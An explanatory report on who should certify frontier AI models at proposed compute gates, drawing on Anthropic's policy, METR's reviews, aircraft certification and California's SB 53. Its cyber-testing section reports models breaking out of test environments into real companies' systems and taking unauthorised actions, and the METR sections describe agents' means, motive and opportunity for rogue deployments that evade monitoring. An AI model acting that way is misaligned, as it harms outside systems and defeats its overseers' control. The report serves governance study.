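# Who certifies an AI model at a compute gate: developers, outside evaluators, national institutes or an international body

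## What is decided at a compute gate, and who could decide it?

A compute gate is a proposed checkpoint in AI regulation. Before a developer could train a model with more computing power than the current limit allows, some body would have to find that the developer's existing models, and the precautions around them, meet agreed criteria. Compute gates are part of plans to halt or slow work on the most capable ("frontier") models and then let it resume in stages. No such gate exists as of December 2026, so any view of who should run one has to rely on draft agreements, the testing that AI companies and governments already do, and older regimes such as aircraft certification and nuclear inspection.

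Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it predicts text well and carries out tasks. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a mass of text, puts the total at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. By this rule, training a model with 140 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × (1.4 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³)).

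Suppose states have agreed a halt under which nobody may train above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the next compute step (the next agreed rise in that limit) goes to 10²⁶. A developer with a model at the limit applies to train with ten times more compute, enough for roughly three times the weights and three times the text. The larger model does not exist yet, so testers can only examine the present one. They check whether it could, say, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and whether the developer's monitoring would catch it misbehaving. Someone must then judge whether the results leave enough margin for a successor of unknown ability. The sign-off, the formal approval that lets the larger run begin, rests partly on measurement and partly on a forecast. It can go wrong by passing a model that fails the criteria (a false pass) or by refusing one that meets them (a false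 refusal).

### The call for a way to slow down

Leaders of the AI companies showed interest in such mechanisms in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that the world would do well to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. A day earlier, its rival OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules. On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version carried 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) noted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

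The signatories' one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By automated AI development, they meant AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems, possibly faster than people can understand or control the results. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, whom Nolan interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), said that those he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party's support. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

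The reasoning behind the request affects who should certify. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so a slowdown holds only if rivals can see that everyone is keeping to it. Nolan reports that experts say the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify this. As Nolan also remarks, the letter is careful and rather vague. It is evidence of demand for a referee more than of agreement on who the referee should be.

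### Why compute triggers the gate and tests decide it

Compute is well suited to regulation because a developer must assemble it before training starts, whereas a dangerous ability exists only once training has produced it. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can in principle find and monitor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for training from 10²² FLOP up to that limit.

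Compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, though, and it is getting worse. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a curve of how the company's models had improved over time at predicting text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that a threshold at that level, used alone, would miss some capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold had also left the rules inapplicable to an incident that summer in which OpenAI models broke out of a test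 environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a forum discussion that backslashN opened in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's very strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶. According to McCandlish, outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. So even counting the compute that triggers the gate requires someone with access to the developer's records or chips.

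The link between compute and ability is loosening mainly because software is improving. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. At threefold a year, software alone would deliver the equivalent of the example's tenfold step in about two years; at 16-fold it would take ten months, and at 60-fold under seven. The higher figures describe progress in matching abilities that already exist, and they may overstate progress at the frontier. A halt that also restricted research on algorithms would slow progress further. Still, a ceiling fixed in FLOP would allow increasingly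 capable models even if everyone obeyed it, and a developer that never applied for a step would never meet the gate, so tests would have to cover models below the ceiling too.

Some of the same people have looked for a better trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed to use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For a text of T tokens it is

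L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Developers would adopt "common limits" based on this and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. That is in effect a gate with a different meter on it.

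Pretraining loss is itself a flawed measure. A company that splits its text into more, shorter tokens gets a lower loss per token for the same skill, and Davidmanheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text more finely than OpenAI. Measuring loss per character would remove that distortion. Kaplan's objection is more fundamental, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that a developer could deliberately worsen its loss figure with very little effort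 and without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could manipulate the figure, though they would accept a loss limit as one part of a larger scheme.

Kaplan wants a record of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, as well as its loss. None of these three can be read off directly, because each requires a tester who can get the model to show what it can do. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear as loss keeps falling, but he concedes that he does not know what they will be and thinks today's tests may not cover them. A regulator can use compute or loss to decide when to examine a model, but whether the developer may continue depends on what skilled testers find, and therefore on who those testers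 are.

### The jobs inside "certification"

Certifying an AI model at a compute gate involves at least six jobs, and a different body could do each one, though people usually speak of a single body certifying a product.

| Job | What it involves in the example | A possible holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the test standard | Saying which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and what result is too high | A panel that several states appoint |
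| Running the tests | Drawing out the full abilities of the 10²⁵ model (elicitation) and recording what it does | An outside evaluator, or the developer under observation |
| Reviewing the evidence | Judging whether the tests were good enough and whether the results support a larger run | Experts who did not run the tests |
| Signing | Granting or refusing the 10²⁶ run, and answering for the decision | A national regulator or a council of states |
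| Checking the certifier | Auditing the testers and reviewers, and withdrawing recognition if they fail | An accreditation authority |
| Hearing appeals | Reconsidering a refusal that the developer disputes, or an approval that another state disputes | A tribunal |

The skills needed differ from row to row. Running the tests takes engineers who know how to draw out a model's full abilities. Signing takes legal authority, and the signatory may never touch the model. Whoever wrote the standard settled much of the outcome before anyone signs, by choosing what counts as too dangerous. A developer certifies itself if it signs for itself, even if a contractor ran every test, but not if it only runs the tests on its own machines while outsiders watch and others decide. Splitting the work among several bodies adds time for handovers, and each body can blame the next when something goes wrong.

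Product regulation already has standard terms for part of this, defined in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. The standard classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest as a user, as when an airline inspects an aircraft it is about to buy. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user interest. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, system or person meets requirements. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that an assessor, such as a laboratory, is competent and impartial enough to do a particular kind of assessment, and it does not establish that the products assessed are safe.

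Strictly speaking, "self-certification" is a contradiction, because under the standard a supplier's own statement is a declaration. Writers on AI policy use certification more broadly, to cover testing, reviewing and formally stating that the criteria are met, and in that sense a developer can certify itself. The second-party category matters a good deal at a compute gate. A government laboratory testing a private company's model may look like a third party, but if the same government intends to use the model in its armed forces or intelligence services, it has an interest as a user, and a rival state is unlikely to regard the laboratory as neutral.

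### Four criteria for choosing a certifier

Competence is the ability to draw out what a model can do and judge the evidence correctly. Even specialists may lack it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, the AI Futures Project warns that limits based on risk estimates would require competent third parties to exist.

Access means what the certifier can see, from an ordinary user's view of the model to the company's internal records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But an evaluator may see evidence that it cannot publish. METR, a non-profit evaluator, gave its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most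 of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A certifier has a conflict of interest when it gains or loses by the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this concern about Amodei, whose plan to slow the industry came while Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Outside assessors are vulnerable too. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press any assessor to find their models safe.

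Trust between states means that one government will act on an approval signed by another government's certifier. A halt that binds both the United States and China would need this trust, though a purely domestic gate would not. Even a certifier with excellent engineers and full access would be of little use to such a halt if Beijing or Washington believed its approvals were meant to hide something.

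The criteria conflict. A developer knows its model best and has full access to it, but also has the most to gain if it passes. Rival states might accept an international body more readily, but it would have to recruit engineers and gain access to models from scratch.

### What the published plans leave open

Most of the roles are still unassigned. *Pacing the Frontier* assigns none of the six jobs; it asks one government to support an effort to build the tools. Pachocki would have developers jointly work out how to evaluate models and challenge each other's safety arguments, which covers the standard and some of the review, but his proposal for common limits doesn't specify who would declare that a milestone has been reached. If the developers declare it themselves, they will be certifying their own models as a group.

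In the AI Futures Project's preferred scheme, the government sets a maximum risk (for example, less than 1% existential risk per month) and appoints several outside assessors, each with the access of an employee. A weighted average of their estimates determines whether a company is within the limit. This separates setting the standard from assessing companies against it, and keeps any single assessor from deciding the result. The group also proposes a simpler scheme that limits how much compute companies may spend on improving their models, but leaves open whether the auditors should be private or governmental. It wrote the proposals in about a week, for a domestic US system, and calls them all tentative. Averaging the estimates would not settle whether China would accept them from assessors appointed by the US government.

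## Can developers certify their own models?

AI companies already approve their own models, under safety frameworks that they write and can change. These procedures are the closest existing thing to a compute gate. Anthropic's is worth examining in detail because the company publishes most of its rules and, in 2026, let an outside evaluator check one of its most important judgements against internal data.

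### How Anthropic approves a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The policy has thresholds for four dangers. The first is that a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second is that a model might substitute for the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones. The third is that AI systems with wide access inside a company might sabotage its work, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. The fourth is that AI might automate research, including research on AI.

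Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on its released models. The report also covers unreleased models already in use inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than those covered before. Anthropic's specialists test the models and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in the argument. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the "responsible scaling officer", co-founder Sam McCandlish, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group without shares in the company that chooses some of its directors. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only if the case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, known as a marginal risk argument.

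Anthropic writes the standard, runs the tests, reviews the evidence and signs off. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but does not judge its conclusions. Outside experts may also review a risk report, and the trust can require one of these reviews, but the reviewers cannot block a model.

At a compute gate, a developer would have to certify a model before the training run, but Anthropic's reporting schedule starts later. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use is significantly more dangerous than its predecessors. The August 2026 report revealed an unreleased "Model 2" that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment,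 which is closer to a gate but still comes after training.

### Looser promises, fuller reports

Anthropic's rules used to look more like a gate. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, the company could store or deploy a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. But Anthropic could change what it required. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, pointed out that the company had narrowed its security standard about a week before announcing that the standard was in effect. The narrower version no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

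In Version 3.0, announced on February 24, Anthropic (2026) went further. It now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to taking the stricter measures alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI had already allowed for this situation in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

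Other parts of the policy became tighter. The regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals are new. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a report, outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Oxford-based research group GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still depends largely on self-reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

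The thresholds have changed too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the test for new biological and chemical weapons used to be whether a model could "significantly help" and is now whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model could help a weapons team a great deal without replacing its best scientist, so the new wording is harder to trigger. The new wording may also better describe what would cause a catastrophe, but an applicant at a gate should not choose between them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to modify or ignore any threshold they cross in a way that seems harmless.

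### What developers have in their favour

The developer knows how it trained the model, on which tasks, and where earlier versions failed. It can remove safeguards for a test, retrain the model to perform as well as it can, and use large amounts of compute on elicitation. Outsiders often depend on what the developer tells them. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten business days. Outside certification may add little if the assessment relies mostly on the developer's information.

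Developers can also test faster than outside evaluators. METR's deeper investigation of Anthropic in 2026 ran from August 12 to October 29. Its verdict, published on November 5, covered the models as of July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. A developer can test during training and repeat a test the same afternoon. It can also test on its own machines, which avoids creating outside copies of the weights that could be stolen.

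Developers do not always clear their own models. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models and disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off. On November 30, while the company was preparing to sell shares, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that a developer can act against its short-term commercial interest. It is weaker evidence that developers can be relied on to certify their own models at a compute gate, because a company that pauses releases can still train larger models or use them internally, and can end the pause itself.

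### Revenue and rivalry

A developer refused at a gate would lose the sales its next model could bring, and possibly its lead over competitors. The executives who sign the certificate would also feel that loss. This can affect the result even if they don't lie, because testing leaves room for judgement about which outliers to explain away, how hard to test the model and when the evidence is good enough.

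An agreed halt would weaken one of Anthropic's reasons for loosening its rules, because no rival could legally move ahead while Anthropic waited. Anthropic's policy includes commitments that apply if it can be confident that other leading developers are taking similar precautions. But the first company through the gate would still gain an advantage, so competition would push developers to pass the test early rather than ignore the limit.

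Anthropic, which does not argue for permanent self-certification, writes in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

METR's (2026) review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives a small example of what can go wrong. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6, and its summary counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A certifier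 at a compute gate would not have such later evidence about the model it was asked to allow.

### The dispute over a factor of two

METR's review of the August report concerned Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, automation has reached a worrying degree if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has dramatically accelerated. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects abilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the change. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more compute together normally multiply a developer's effective compute by 9 each year, at the doubled rate they would multiply it by 9² = 81.

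In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It rated the risk from automated research as low and considered the threshold unmet. According to a Benzinga article, it had become less sure of this because models did so well on its most concrete task tests that the scores no longer showed improvement.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under 2. The company thought this was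 more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's wider investigation covered the months up to October and drew on training records, interviews and scores for unreleased models. Its main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. After October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024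 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up in October to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Readers cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions.

With estimates this wide, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that has to show progress is below double the old rate cannot pass on this evidence, but it passes if someone else has to show that progress is above double. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is. That determination also affects outside scrutiny, because external review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's finding that its models had not crossed it therefore exempted the company from that requirement, though it gave METR access anyway.

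In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and was giving a personal view. By then, Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra's rough model also suggests that a doubling in the pace of AI progress is a late warning. Part of normal progress comes from growth in training compute, so if AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that has to become perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Suppose the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × compute for experiments). With the same compute, researchers would then need to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra puts the figure today at perhaps ten, because the easy discoveries are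 made first. The model is very simple, and the true number could be quite different. But if it is even roughly right, a company could multiply its researchers' effective work several times over and still truthfully report that it had not reached the threshold.

Anthropic and METR would have given the same answer if sign-off had depended only on the risk from the July models. They disagreed about whether the warning had been triggered, which is more relevant to a compute gate because the gate is meant to judge the next model.

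### Cyber tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026 several developers failed to run dangerous tests safely, which the argument from competence assumes they can do. To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, testers switch off its safeguards and have it attack a simulated target. Between July 30 and September 9 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

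In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed a failure of its operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. It planned an independent review by METR. Other developers had similar incidents. Besides the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems, Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

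A developer that makes containment mistakes like these may still measure a model's abilities correctly, and the incidents revealed a good deal about what the models could do. But they also show that a company can be wrong about the conditions of its own test, and a tester who believes a model is attacking a dummy network will misread its behaviour. Handing the tests to someone else would not automatically solve this. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Whoever runs the tests, a second team should confirm that the environment is sealed before testing begins.

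### Boeing and the 737 MAX

For decades, aviation has taken a middle course in which a company's employees certify its products on the government's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported to the agency on certification matters. Under a system introduced in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, manufacturers selected and managed these employees themselves. The FAA kept the right to decide which questions to delegate.

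The FAA delegated more and more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Too little attention went to MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and during development Boeing made it considerably more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. False sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push the nose down on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

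The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The agency had received information in fragments, through groups that did not piece it together. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

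*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but neither they nor Boeing told the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an extension of an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding employees with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

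In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary still advised keeping delegation, concluding that the overall system was effective and had contributed to an excellent safety record. Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person whom a manufacturer selects for delegated work. Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

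In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still affect an employee's pay and place in the order of lay-offs. Foreign regulators began to check American certificates more closely.

The comparison is in some ways generous to AI developers. The FAA had detailed safety standards and legal power over Boeing, and it could take back any question it had delegated. But it relied largely on Boeing to learn which questions were dangerous. A body that delegated tests at a compute gate would have the same problem and far less experience of its own. Just as Boeing could make a hazardous function look like a minor change, an AI developer could present a new ability as a small improvement on an old one, and might sincerely believe that it was.

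### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives developers more responsibility than the FAA gave Boeing. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, and they must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them and decides on precautions, but the company chooses the thresholds. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

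California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model. The developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to use any. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

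California's SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence, which public bodies can use to check their claims and write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how the state is implementing the law, explains this approach by noting that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. How much checking happens will depend on choices still to be made, such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials sort incident reports.

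Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they also want California to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The small supply of experts makes that capacity harder to build. Since working on the study, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

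SB 53 could give a gate's certifier a useful record of what a developer had promised, tested and admitted, but it does not require an official to approve a model. A company can comply with the law by accurately describing a weak framework and following it, and it can start its next training run without approval.

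## Can outside evaluators stay independent of the companies they test?

An outside evaluator loses no sales when a model fails, so it lacks the most obvious conflict of interest in self-certification. But a company can still influence it. If the company chooses and pays the evaluator, a strict evaluator risks losing the work to a lenient one. The company may also decide which models, records and staff the evaluator sees, and it may have the right to block the report or remove parts of it.

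Companies have long been able to influence the accounting firms they pay to audit them. Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work in 2000. Rejecting Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. METR avoids this pressure by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

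METR still depends on the companies for access. Its public list has 15 evaluations of particular models since March 2023, and it did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without permission because anyone could download their weights. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test public products but would lose most of its view of what happens inside the companies.

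### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies the same assessment to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers the AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, that the companies used internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers. Each also shared unpublished information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the company decide which confidential details could be made public, and then wrote the public report.

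METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered their means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of potential rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

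The companies had no right to approve METR's public report and received only a week's notice of the draft, whereas some earlier contracts had required METR to get a company's approval for certain reports. But any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details. METR noted these cuts only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It explains all this by its need for good working relationships. A reader commented below METR's summary that the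 evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weakly supported claim is often good editing. Companies' ability to leave without public notice is more troubling, because readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. If companies leave when the findings are bad, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

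A compute gate would change this bargain. A company that quit an evaluation halfway would have no certificate and could not start its larger run, so it would need the evaluation at least as much as the evaluator needed its cooperation. It would also care more than it does today about who the evaluator was. A developer that publishes a voluntary review may want a respected critic, but one that needs a certificate by a deadline has a reason to choose the most lenient evaluator.

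### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic went deeper than the pilot. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. According to a passage from METR's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic shared figures on both stages of training, the compute spent on each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but, as Brinsa notes, Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

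Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information on most of the key evidence. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence would matter most at a compute gate because it concerns what the next models will be like. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot read the analysis behind it.

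Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern is serious, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would work against a slowdown. But it justifies withholding the evidence from competitors, not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. At a compute gate, the evaluator could give the signatory everything and the public a shorter version.

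Anthropic's control over access also limited the investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on the point. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

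There is fairly good evidence that METR criticises companies anyway. It publicly disputed the warning threshold. When Anthropic prepared changes to the February risk report in response to METR's criticism, METR published both its original and updated reviews, listed the differences and recommended the original to readers. Otherwise, a company could keep criticism from readers by correcting its report before the review was published.

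On October 20, METR reviewed another section of the August report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It doubted that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. Reading the unredacted report also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, and it recommended that the company publish four pieces of withheld information.

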